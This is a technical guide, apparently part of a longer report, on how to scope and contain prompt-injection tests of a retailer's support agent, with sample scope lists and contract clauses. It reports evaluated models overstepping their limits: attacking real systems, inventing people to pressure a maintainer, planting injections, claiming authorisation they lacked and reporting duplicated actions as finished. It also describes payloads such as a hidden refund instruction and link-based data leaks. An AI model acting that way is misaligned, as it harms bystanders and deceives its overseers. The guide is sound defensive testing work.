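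The most direct lesson is that testers need to check their isolation. Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about whether the machines could reach the internet, and checking every access path before the runs could have corrected this. The retailer could just as easily make the same mistake by assuming that fetch_page reaches only the testers' pages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also calls for them to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. The agent in the courier example did this when the imitation page failed to load.

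The lack of a stated scope is relevant to injection tests too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the model's instructions in the exercise with the matching name included the target's name and internal addresses. According to Anthropic, no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where to find its target doesn't tell it to leave other systems alone. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It wants the boundaries written as instructions, such as not to access the internet, rather than as claims that there is no internet access.

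This advice needs changing for an injection test because the retailer's standing instructions are part of what the testers are attacking, and an added warning to touch only test customers could change how the agent responds to a payload. The warning might not work anyway. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in its input and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The retailer should therefore give the lists to the testers and to the engineers who restrict the tools, and keep them out of the agent's prompt.

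Name collisions are at least as big a risk in an injection test, because payloads contain many invented names. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but the check missed this obscure domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the real site. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests included unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a short trial would probably not have revealed the problem.

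In the coat email, the tester needs an address for the imaginary returns desk. If the tester makes up a domain and somebody owns it, a successful attack sends a customer's record to a stranger. Irregular recommends rechecking names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. The agent can also claim an unused name itself. Mythos 5 published a package under an unregistered name that appeared in a fictional company document.

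The safest choice for an invented website is a subdomain of a domain the testers already own. Internet standards also reserve a few endings, including .example and .test, that nobody can register. These endings are fine for names that only appear in the text, but they don't work for mail that has to travel over the public internet.

The models' behaviour and the rates at which they left the exercise don't apply to the retailer's test. The models were instructed to break into systems, they ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The retailer's agent also has no way to publish a package. But the injection test is more exposed in one respect, because it is designed to make the agent do something its owner didn't want, whereas the capture-the-flag models left the exercise in only a tiny fraction of runs. The agent's actions therefore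 have to stay within the action list in every successful run.

### Public pages and shared documents

Lowenstein Sandler emphasises that Claude neither reached nor knew of the 15 systems that ran its package. It put the package in a public place, and the systems fetched it during normal operation. A payload on a public web page can spread in the same way. Search engines may copy the page, and a stranger's shopping assistant may read it and follow the instructions. Nobody could list every reader of such a page.

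To test how the retailer's agent handles a malicious product review, the testers should therefore copy a review page to their own server and plant the payload there. The server can accept requests only from the agent's address. A notice asking search engines to stay away is a weaker protection, because a crawler can ignore it. The testers can also write the payload to refer only to test orders and test addresses, so that any other agent that reads it has little to act on.

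Shared documents look more private than they are. Anyone who can open a document may have an AI assistant that searches all their files and could find the payload while answering an unrelated question. A document may also inherit its permissions from a folder that much of the company can read. The planting list should therefore give the document's exact identifier, and the reader list should include every account that can open it. The easiest way to keep the reader list short is to put the document in a new folder that only the agent's account and the testers can open.

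### Other customers and other agents

An assessment by ZwillGen, a law firm that also tests AI products for clients, shows how far a test of one account can reach. The original version of its article, which Mondaq carried in July 2026, describes an authorised test of a consumer personal assistant. The team gained full control of the backend environment where the agent ran, using only the chat window available to any user. The testers removed the agent's written safety rules and turned it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform. They also had it write a message with a hidden payload for a second agent, as a proof of concept for an attack that would spread from one user's assistant to another's.

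The team didn't carry out the further attacks that the agent had planned against its own environment, because the plan was enough to establish the finding. Stopping there seems sensible. A platform's owner can put its own backend on the action list, but it can't authorize attacks on its users' mailboxes. If the testers want to see whether a payload spreads between users, they should own both accounts.

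ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026, revised 28 August) lists what the firm settles before a test starts, including test accounts, environments, data boundaries and prohibited actions. It also describes a gym member in Australia who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant cancelled another member's hold, which moved its user up one place on the waiting list, although nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to interfere with anyone else's booking.

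Tests in a shop can harm bystanders in similar ways. If a test order reserves the last coat in a size, a real customer can't buy it. Test orders therefore need test products as well as test customers.

When agents pass work to each other, both the reader list and the action list get longer. Suppose the retailer's warehouse has a second agent that reads tickets and sends a courier whenever a note records a return. The support agent has no tool for sending couriers, but it could cause one to be sent by saving a false note. Whoever drafts the lists should follow each handover and either add the next agent and everything its tools can affect, or cut the connection during the test. ZwillGen mentions reports of agent chains in which each agent chose the next target and forwarded the instructions without further help from the attacker. A payload that asks the agent to forward it is therefore out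 of scope unless every agent it could reach is on the lists.

### Systems discovered during the test

Testers may also find a system that nobody listed, such as an old customer database that search_customers can still query. A system isn't necessarily part of the test just because the agent can reach it.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the same assumption in the runs against the company with the matching name. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic's researchers later inserted questions at various points in the transcript. The model said it had authorisation in 75% of its answers, but whenever the researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted that it had no permission.

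Testers also shouldn't count on the agent to stop on its own. The research model that did so may have been a lucky case. When Anthropic replayed its run from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

When testers discover an unlisted system, they should record how the agent reached it and then leave it alone until someone with authority adds it to the action list in writing. Approval could take an hour if the retailer owns the system. If a third party owns it, the retailer has to get consent first, which may take longer than the test. In the meantime, testers can report that a hijacked agent could reach the system, which is already a useful finding.

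### The lists for the retailer's agent

In the lists below, names ending in .example stand in for domains that the retailer and the testing firm own. Every entry remains subject to the consent table.

| List | Identifier | What the entry allows |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | support-test@retailer.example, in ticketing tenant 48213 | Testers may send payloads to this inbox |
| Planting | Test orders T-1001 to T-1020 | Testers may put payloads in the delivery instructions |
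| Planting | pages.tester.example | Testers may put payloads on these pages, which open only for the agent's address, 203.0.113.20 |
| Reader | Agent installation SA-7, using service account agent-sa7 and model account M-311 | The agent may read payloads through its tools |
| Reader | Accounts tester-1 to tester-4 | Testers may read payloads to check results |
| Action | support-test@retailer.example | read_inbox may collect its mail |
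| Action | Customer records TC-01 to TC-20 | search_customers may return them |
| Action | pages.tester.example | fetch_page may download its pages, but not follow links to other hosts |
| Action | Tickets of customers TC-01 to TC-20, in ticketing tenant 48213 | save_note may add notes to them |
| Action | Addresses ending in @mail.tester.example | send_email may write to them |
| Action | Test orders T-1001 to T-1020 and the test cards that paid for them | issue_refund may refund them |

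The clauses that go with the lists could read as follows.

1. Testers put payloads only in places on the planting list. They post none on public pages, or in documents that anyone outside the reader list can open.
2. The retailer turns off every other agent and AI feature that could read a test ticket, including the ticketing company's.
3. If the agent acts on anything outside the action list, the test has gone out of scope, even if every tester followed the rules.
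4. Anything not on the lists is out of scope, including systems that the testers discover along the way. Only the people who signed the authorisation can add an entry, and they do so in writing.
5. Before the first run each day, an engineer at the retailer confirms that the agent's tools can reach every entry on the action list. The engineer also confirms that they can't reach a control page that the testers host outside it.
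6. Testers check every invented company, domain, email address and software package against domain registration records, a web search and the public package registries, including PyPI and npm. They do this when they write the payload and again before each day's first run, and they replace any name that matches a real one.
7. A name that nobody has registered doesn't pass the check on that ground alone. Invented domains must be subdomains of one that the retailer or the testing firm owns, or have a reserved ending. Test material mentions no invented software package unless the retailer controls that name in the registry.

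## Choosing between simulated tools, a staging copy and the live system

The scope lists define what the testers may attack, but not how much of the system around the agent is real during the test. In a simulation, the retailer runs its usual model and agent program but replaces the tools with stubs. A staging copy is a separate installation of the real system, with test accounts and data. In a live test, the payload goes to the agent that is answering real customers.

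If the coat email hijacks the agent in a simulation, the model calls issue_refund and a stub returns a response, so no money moves. On a staging copy, the payment processor refunds a test card. On the live system, the agent might also issue only that refund, but read_inbox has just given it forty real customers' emails, and nothing guarantees that a hijacked agent will touch only the tester's order.

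| Setting | What it can show | What it can damage | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which tool calls the model requests after reading a payload, over hundreds of runs | Very little, although the model host still receives every payload | Building the imitation tools, and model fees |
| Staging copy | Whether real filters, permissions and integrations let the payload in and the action through | Anything it shares with the live system, such as a payment account | Vendors' consent, test accounts, and engineers' time to keep the copy up to date |
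| Live system | What the deployed agent does with its current settings and workload | Real customers' data, money and mail | Constant supervision, and putting right whatever goes wrong |

### How simulated platforms work

Much of the current research builds on AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases across four simulated environments (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026, *GitInject*). A security case gives the agent an ordinary task and plants an attacker's instruction in something a tool returns. A test program intercepts the agent's tool calls and answers them itself, so no call reaches a real service. Developers still use AgentDojo to test defences. In *AgentSentry*, for example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful AgentDojo attacks against their defence.

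Later platforms imitate real services more closely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that AgentDojo's tools are static, with the injected text hard-coded into their output. Their platform covers 14 domains, including customer service, and has more than 50 environments that copy services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each environment has a working database, so a payment the agent makes early in a run still appears on the account later. The tools have the same names, descriptions and formats as the originals. Testers can reset an environment to any saved state and run many copies in parallel.

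After each run, a checking program inspects the environment, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. The agent's final message is less reliable evidence, because some agents carried out the harmful action and then wrote a refusal.

The team ran 1,998 indirect injection tasks against eight combinations of model and agent program. Attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running GPT-5.5, and 55.7% of the time against Google's agent framework running Gemini 3 Pro. On customer service tasks, the rate for the Google combination was 75.1%. The agent program also affected the results. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw. The simulation therefore has to include the retailer's own agent program and standing instructions, or the results will be for a different agent.

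*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) concentrates on the attacker. Its 215 scenarios cover 24 imitation business services, and a second model writes a fresh payload for each run. If the payload fails, the attacking model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The payloads exploit gaps in the user's request rather than crudely ordering the agent to ignore all instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an account summary emailed to the account's owner, and a planted note says that such summaries now go to a different address. Without a filter on the tool results, attack success rates across eight models ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

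These rates don't estimate the retailer's chance of losing money. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly fallen for the attack. They also counted partial successes. They work for StackOne, whose own filter does very well in the same paper, but they call their rates an upper bound and put more weight on how the models ranked. The DecodingTrust attacks had likewise all succeeded against a GPT-5.1 agent before they were tried on other agents. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use each result to choose the next attack. They warn that their results show what the testing discovers, "not how often failures occur in real deployments".

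A clean result can also mislead. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned three agent-safety benchmarks into sets of safety rules, gave the rules to agents and generated new scenarios for the same tools. The agents still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new scenarios. The main experiments used small models that are now old, and there was no attacker, so the figure doesn't apply directly to injection, but it is a good reason to keep testing after an agent passes a benchmark.

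The DecodingTrust benchmark, which simulates whole industries, took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus roughly $120,000 in model fees. The retailer needs only six imitation tools and a small database of invented customers, which one engineer could probably build in a week or two.

### Whether simulated results carry over

There is little direct evidence that an attack's result in simulation predicts its result on a deployed product. The best comparison comes from agents that review code on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues built a framework that creates a temporary project there, plants a payload, lets the real review process run, checks what changed and deletes the project. They tried 69 attack routes this way, and 14 worked. They then tried the same routes in three simulators.

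| Simulator | Working attacks it identified, out of 14 | Failed attacks it wrongly marked as working, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the real outcome more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they marked every attack as a failure and most attacks failed.

The errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems. In one attack, the payload tells the agent to read a configuration setting in which GitHub's own software has stored an access token. The simulated command line lacks this setting, so it returns nothing and the attack appears to fail. On the real machine, the agent gets the token. In other cases, an attack appeared to succeed in simulation but would fail on the real system, which had a protection that the simulator lacked, such as a block on outgoing traffic.

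Ten missed attacks out of 14 is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately included attacks that depend on the real machine, and they point out that nobody designed these simulators for code review. But the retailer could easily make the same kind of mistake. If the ticketing system strips white text from emails before the agent reads them, the coat email will work in simulation but fail on the live system. If the real search_customers returns an old comments field that the simulated version lacks, the simulation will miss a working injection channel.

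Researchers disagree about how well simulated attacks transfer. Chen and colleagues, the DecodingTrust team, argue that results carry over to real services when the tools and interfaces are copied faithfully, but their main experiments show attacks carrying over from one agent to another within the platform. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another simulated benchmark, uses attacks that were each written for the tools and records of one invented environment, and says they would need redesigning for a real deployment. That claim is plausible, though it comes from an ethics statement, where researchers have a reason to play down the danger.

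*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which covers airline and retail tasks, concludes that claims about real users need to be checked with people, even when several simulated users agree.

The retailer can reasonably use a simulation to learn what the model will request, but it needs the real system to learn whether the request will take effect. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang and colleagues record when an agent proposes a harmful action, but count the attack as successful only if the action is carried out. A simulated run of the coat email can show only that the model requested the refund.

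### What a staging copy adds, and what it shares

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, built something close to a staging copy. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and gave it a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They chose this setup because a simulated mailbox may leave out contacts, attachments, authorisation and message delivery. Across five models, their 169 attacks succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time. Instructions that an unverified participant posted in a group chat worked every time with all five models.

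Those rates are lower than most of the simulated ones, but the attacks and agents were different, so the difference doesn't show that simulation inflates the rates. The wallet is more useful to the retailer as an example, because it let the researchers observe real transfers while limiting the loss to what they had put in.

A staging copy needs its own credentials to be separate from the live system. The quickest way to make the copy is to duplicate the live system's configuration, but that also duplicates its passwords and keys. If the retailer's copy kept the live payment key, a hijacked agent could refund real orders with real money. If it used the live agent's account with the model host, and the host suspended that account over suspicious payloads, the agent that answers customers would stop too. If the copy sent mail from the live domain, spam complaints about the test could affect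 the delivery of genuine replies.

A staging copy may have to share some keys, accounts or services with the live agent. SA-7, the installation on the reader list, is the retailer's staging copy, but it works in ticketing tenant 48213, which also holds real customers' tickets. Only the permissions of its service account restrict it to the test tickets. An engineer should therefore check every key, account and service that SA-7 uses, replace any it shares with the live agent, and record what limits those that can't be replaced. A useful check is to create a dummy ticket outside the permitted set and try to open it as agent-sa7, which should fail.

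Recordings from the staging copy can also improve the simulation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, collected 85 real-world agent sessions. Gray Swan inserted a payload at a point where an outsider could have written something, then let the tested model continue from there. The retailer could record SA-7 answering a test customer and replay the session from just after read_inbox as often as it liked. But Gray Swan's attacks needed only one turn from the model, and the report warns that replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour.

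### What open internet access cost the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents access to the real internet while they attacked simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents a hacking challenge and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had planted instructions for the agents to find, so these were not injection tests.

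Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant injections for other AI systems. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

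The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, which doesn't require being able to email maintainers. AISI is now building finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

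The retailer can apply the same reasoning to each part of its own system, and can answer almost all of its questions without involving real customers. It needs the real mail filter, but not real recipients, to find out whether the filter removes a payload. Testing whether the processor accepts an unjustified refund requires the real processor and a test card.

If the behaviour occurs in 10 of every 122 runs, testers who do only five runs would miss it about two times in three. In a longer series of live runs, traces of earlier runs can affect later ones. One of AISI's agents left messages, accounts and files on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. In a simulation, testers can erase everything between runs.

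The retailer's agent can't create accounts on GitHub, so the 10 in 122 figure doesn't indicate its risk. However, the agent could still affect real people through the live inbox.

### What to tell the agent about its surroundings

Testers have a good reason not to announce the test. An agent warned about a security exercise might refuse instructions in a coat email that it would otherwise have followed, giving the retailer a falsely reassuring result. Models sometimes remark that they are being tested even when nobody has told them. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined how details of a test environment affected such remarks in the reasoning of Claude 4.5 models. The remarks are an imperfect measure of whether a model suspects a test, since it could respond to the same clues without mentioning them. They also don't show how much its behaviour changed.

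Test data can also reveal that the agent is being tested. A customer called Test Customer 7 with no order history is a fairly strong hint, so the invented customers need ordinary names and plausible purchases.

Testers also have reason to tell the agent more about what to avoid. AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A sentence or two might have prevented some of the 19 actions. The earlier replays of Anthropic's incidents suggest that such reminders help, though not reliably.

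The worst option is to tell the agent that nothing is real when some of it is. Anthropic's evaluation prompts did this by mistake, and AISI is still unsure to what extent its own agents believed their scenario was fictional. An agent that thinks a real refund is simulated has one less reason to be careful with real money. With the opposite mistake, nobody loses anything and the test result is still useful.

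The sensible compromise is to tell the agent truthfully what it may do, and to rely on technical limits in case it ignores those instructions. The retailer already has most of these instructions. SA-7 should have the live agent's refund rule, word for word. The test's scope lists still stay out of the prompt. If the retailer decides that the agent also needs a rule against sending a customer's record to anyone else, it should add the rule to the live agent too and test that version.

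Testers may want to add an instruction to the agent's prompt just for the test, perhaps because a tool on the staging copy has wider access than they would like. They can run the same payloads in simulation with and without the instruction to see how much it changes the results, though this won't reveal every effect. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model staying within its limits, and this holds even when the prompt is carefully worded.

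### Moving a payload from one setting to the next

The retailer should start in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and move a payload out of it only to learn something the simulation can't show. Similarly, *QueryIPI* (2025) developed attacks on simulated coding agents built from the real prompts and tool definitions of products such as Cursor and Copilot, then tried them on the actual products.

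In the code-review comparison, most of the attacks that worked on GitHub had failed in every simulator, so promoting only the payloads that succeed in simulation can miss attacks that work on the real system. A payload that fails because a simulated tool lacks something the real tool has may deserve a staging run more than one that succeeds.

Suppose the coat email produces a refund request in 30 of 100 simulated runs. A staging run is justified because the real ticketing system might remove the white text, and the payment processor might reject a refund for an order with no return. A second version with politer wording produces 34 refund requests, but it raises no new question about the real system, so it stays in simulation. A third version hides its instructions in an attached PDF and fails every time because the simulated read_inbox doesn't return attachments. If the real one does, the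 testers should either make the simulated tool return them too or take that version to staging.

Before any payload reaches SA-7, the testers need its logs from the simulated tools, the vendors' consent and proof that the staging copy is separate from the live system. The logs show what the payload tends to make the agent do, including actions that its author didn't intend. If the agent sometimes looks up the wrong customer, the engineers should check the restriction on customer lookups first.

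The case for a live test is much weaker. Any remaining question would be about a difference between SA-7 and the live agent, and there are usually safer ways to answer it. An engineer can compare the two configurations. To check whether the live inbox keeps hidden text, the retailer can send it an email with a harmless sentence in white type and look for the sentence in the agent's log. This is safer because the email contains no instruction for the agent to obey.

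A live attack might still be justified if, for example, the processor's fraud checks work only on the live payment account. The retailer could then hold back real customers' mail during the run, so that read_inbox returns only the tester's email. Each precaution like this makes the live system a little more like a staging copy, which is acceptable when the question being tested doesn't depend on the part that changed. The retailer probably doesn't need to test the coat email beyond the staging copy.

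The clauses for this agent could read as follows.

1. Testing starts in a simulation. It uses the live agent's model version, program and standing instructions, with imitations of all six tools. Payloads go to the model host only through account M-311, once the host's consent is on file.
2. SA-7 is a staging copy. Before it receives any payload, an engineer lists every key, account and service it uses and replaces those it shares with the live agent. The signatories must approve any exception in writing, including ticketing tenant 48213.
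3. A payload moves to SA-7 only with its simulated logs and a written question that the simulation can't answer. The question names the part of the real system that will answer it. A payload that failed in simulation may move on the same terms.
4. Before the first run on SA-7, the consent table covers every vendor that the run will reach, and an engineer confirms that agent-sa7 can't open a dummy ticket outside the action list.
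5. No payload goes to the live agent unless the signatories add that agent to the reader list for one named payload. They do so only if staging has left a written question open, neither a comparison of settings nor a harmless email can answer it, and the payload's staging runs all stayed within the action list.
6. During a live run, the retailer holds back real customers' mail. Someone who can disable the tools watches every call as it happens.
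7. Nobody tells the agent that its surroundings are simulated, or that it lacks access to something, unless that is true. SA-7 has the live agent's standing instructions, word for word. If testers add an instruction for the test alone, they run the same payloads in simulation with and without it, and report both results.
8. The testers report results from the simulation, SA-7 and the live agent separately, and never combine them into one success rate.

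## Controlling what the tools do during the test

On the staging copy, a hijacked agent makes real tool calls, and the action list only limits what those calls can act on. For example, it lets issue_refund pay back the test orders but doesn't cap the total. It also doesn't cover how other systems respond. If each refund marks a coat as returned in the stock system, the shop may sell a coat it doesn't have. Whoever drafts the rules therefore has to work out the most damaging call each tool would accept, choose a control that limits the damage, and know how that control can fail.

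### Classifying each tool by its worst effect

The agent's normal use of a tool is a poor guide to the tool's risk, because a successful attacker influences the arguments, the details the model fills in, such as a recipient or an order number. The same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into risk tiers, classifies adding a private calendar event as a reversible change with little impact, but rescheduling a meeting as externally visible if the call also notifies the attendees.

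An engineer can classify a tool as follows.

1. List every argument the tool accepts, including the optional ones.
2. Call the tool directly on test data, without the model, and compare the system before and after.
3. Trace what other systems do in response.
4. Give the tool every class in the table below that fits its worst possible call.
5. If someone later restricts the arguments, classify the restricted tool again.

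| Class | What the worst call can do | The retailer's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Return information and change nothing | search_customers |
| Change that can be undone | Alter something that the retailer can put back | read_inbox, which marks emails as read |
| Change that can't be undone | Destroy the only copy of something, or leave a record that others have already acted on | save_note |
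| Contact with outsiders | Deliver a message or a request to someone outside the retailer | send_email, fetch_page |
| Spending | Move money or run up a bill | issue_refund |
| Running code | Execute commands, or write a file that another program will execute | None |

It is hard to tell which changes can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent's operator can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Anyone at the retailer can delete a false note, but the note fails the last condition if the ticketing company's software has already summarised it. A separate class covers actions that someone can make good at a known cost, such as a refund to a test card, which the testers can pay back. Waghmare and Sufi class any unclassified tool as irreversible,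 which is a sensible default for the retailer too.

Developers can label a tool that uses the MCP standard as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world, but nothing checks the label against what the tool does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, requires programs to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March blog post, the standard's maintainers (Model Context Protocol (2026)) call every label a hint and point out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee. An accurate label can also mislead because it describes one tool in isolation, and searching email is much more dangerous when the agent can also send the results to a stranger.

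Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels on 481 tools with their own ratings and found differences for 118. They rated ten tools irreversible that the developers had marked read-only. These differences don't give an error rate for the labels, because the ratings were drafts made with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI help, the new ratings matched the drafts for only 75. Rating a tool from its description is evidently difficult, but the retailer has only six tools and can try each one.

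### How a tool that only reads can leak

Together, search_customers and fetch_page can leak a customer's address, even though neither seems able to do much harm alone. A payload could tell the agent to check a return on a tracking page and add the customer's postcode to the end of the link. To download the page, fetch_page has to send the whole link to the server, which will normally log it. The attacker can then read the postcode in the log, whatever the page contains or the agent writes in its reply. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that the request can happen in the background, when an agent loads an embedded image or previews a link.

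A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a link to a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere. OpenAI lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The retailer can't do this for the test, because no crawler has seen the testers' private pages. Instead, it can block every host except pages.tester.example and let the agent add anything to links there, because the testers own that server and the customers are invented.

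The order of the calls matters as well. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read data, requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an allowlist. They applied it to recorded runs from two benchmarks, including AgentDojo. They could identify the harmful call in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule that flagged only calls that change something would have stopped 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats web pages as a way for data to leave. However, it would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and the recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

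Some read operations also change things. The retailer's read_inbox tool returns only unread emails and marks them as read, so unless someone resets the inbox, the agent will find nothing on the second run and the attack will appear to have failed. Opening a link can confirm a return, as in the earlier courier example. A search tool may have an option to save its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi report that a browser's search tool was recommended for a read-only rating because this option had been overlooked.

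### Effects in other systems

Many business systems use webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to another system when something changes. If the ticketing system posts each new note to a staff chat channel, it will also post a false note containing a link with a customer's postcode at the end. The chat app may then request the linked page to build a preview, which sends the postcode to the attacker. The security vendor PromptArmor warns in *Threat Intelligence* that previews in apps such as Telegram and Slack make the same type of request as a click, without anyone clicking. Willison (2024), crediting the security researcher Johann Rehberger, noted that an app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

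The other tools have similar effects. A refund may generate a receipt, change the stock level and add an entry to the accounts. An email may get an automatic reply, which arrives in the test inbox and becomes the input for the next run. If the agent answers it and gets another automatic reply, the exchange can continue until somebody notices.

Saved information can also turn an innocent request into a harmful one. Chen and colleagues, who built the DecodingTrust platform, describe an attack that plants several requests in different places. One gets the agent to change the user's emergency contact, and another asks it to send a deposit to the emergency contact. The deposit goes to the attacker only because the agent changed the contact earlier. The retailer's agent has no separate memory, but old notes have the same effect if read_inbox returns them with a customer's next email. A note from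 Monday's run could then affect Tuesday's result.

An engineer can find most of these effects by making one harmless call to each tool with an invented word that appears nowhere else, then searching every connected system for that word a day later. The settings pages of the ticketing and payment accounts probably also list their webhooks and automatic rules. The retailer can then switch each one off for the test accounts or send its output to an address that only records it. The test report should list what the retailer switched off, since a real attack would have triggered it.

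### Why the controls sit outside the model

Telling the agent not to misuse a tool isn't a reliable limit, because a hijacked agent may ignore the instruction. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of attacks by the company's red team, mostly on agents connected to chat systems. The team routinely got past warnings in the system prompt and second models meant to judge whether requests were safe. Agents regularly complied when testers claimed to be debugging or to be admin users. The testers could talk to the agents directly, which the retailer's attacker can't, but that attacker can put the same false claims in an email.

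A control outside the model acts on a request after the model has written it. The program that runs the agent loop can check each call with ordinary code before passing it on, and it can hold passwords that the model never sees. DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, supports such a check. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no later code can reverse the check's denial of a call. The network and the service that carries out the action can also impose limits, which still work if the program running the loop has a bug.

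### Stubs and repeated calls

Replacing tools with stubs is the safest control because the agent's calls trigger no real action. Ying and colleagues kept the framework's real agent loop but replaced sensitive tools, such as email and money transfer, with stubs that logged each call and returned an invented result. This let them do 14,560 runs without emailing or paying anyone.

A stub can still spoil the result if its answers don't reflect what the agent has done. The imitation tools that Zhang and colleagues built for *CART* return fixed answers. If the retailer's stubs did the same, the agent could issue a refund, look up the order and find no refund, so it might try again. The issue_refund stub should therefore return a normal confirmation with a reference number, and the imitation database should then show the refund.

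Returning an error message is worse because it can inflate the count of attacks. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, programs should pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A stub that always fails could therefore lead an agent to make five refund requests instead of one, and a tester who counts requests would record five attacks. Counting the runs with at least one request avoids the overcount.

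With a real tool, each retry may repeat the action. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services, where writes sometimes timed out or returned an error. When the models could look up what had happened, the strongest ones almost never repeated an action that had already gone through. When the original request was still on its way, a look-up found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

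The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. When every service accepted keys, the share of Li's episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out at first or changed it on a retry, so most of them would probably disappear if the program attached the key. If the service doesn't accept keys, the program can check the service's records before it allows a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found significantly fewer duplicates with this method, though it can also fail when a request is still on its way.

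### Redirects, narrow credentials and blocked traffic

For send_email, the program can replace any recipient outside the testers' domain with a mailbox inside it. The agent sees a normal confirmation, the message stays on the action list, and the testers can read what would have leaked. The log has to keep the original recipient so the testers can tell an attack from an ordinary reply. The most likely mistake is to rewrite the main address but forget the cc and bcc fields. A forwarding rule on the test mailbox could also send the message back out.

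Narrow credentials, like those of agent-sa7, limit the tools that read and write records. NVIDIA recommends giving the agent short-lived tokens with few permissions, which the owner revokes once the task is complete, and keeping all lasting passwords out of its reach. However, accounts often get permissions from groups and may inherit access that nobody meant to give them. If a token expires during the test, every later attack fails and the agent appears to have resisted it.

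Network restrictions are the last barrier for fetch_page. The retailer should block all outbound traffic from SA-7 and then open only the paths the test needs. NVIDIA's team found that blocking traffic slowed its attacks considerably, because the team had to work through the agent instead of connecting to the machine directly. But data can still leave through any open path. When the team could not send passwords out over the network, it could still get the agent to reveal them in the chat. In the retailer's case, the open path is the reply to the customer.

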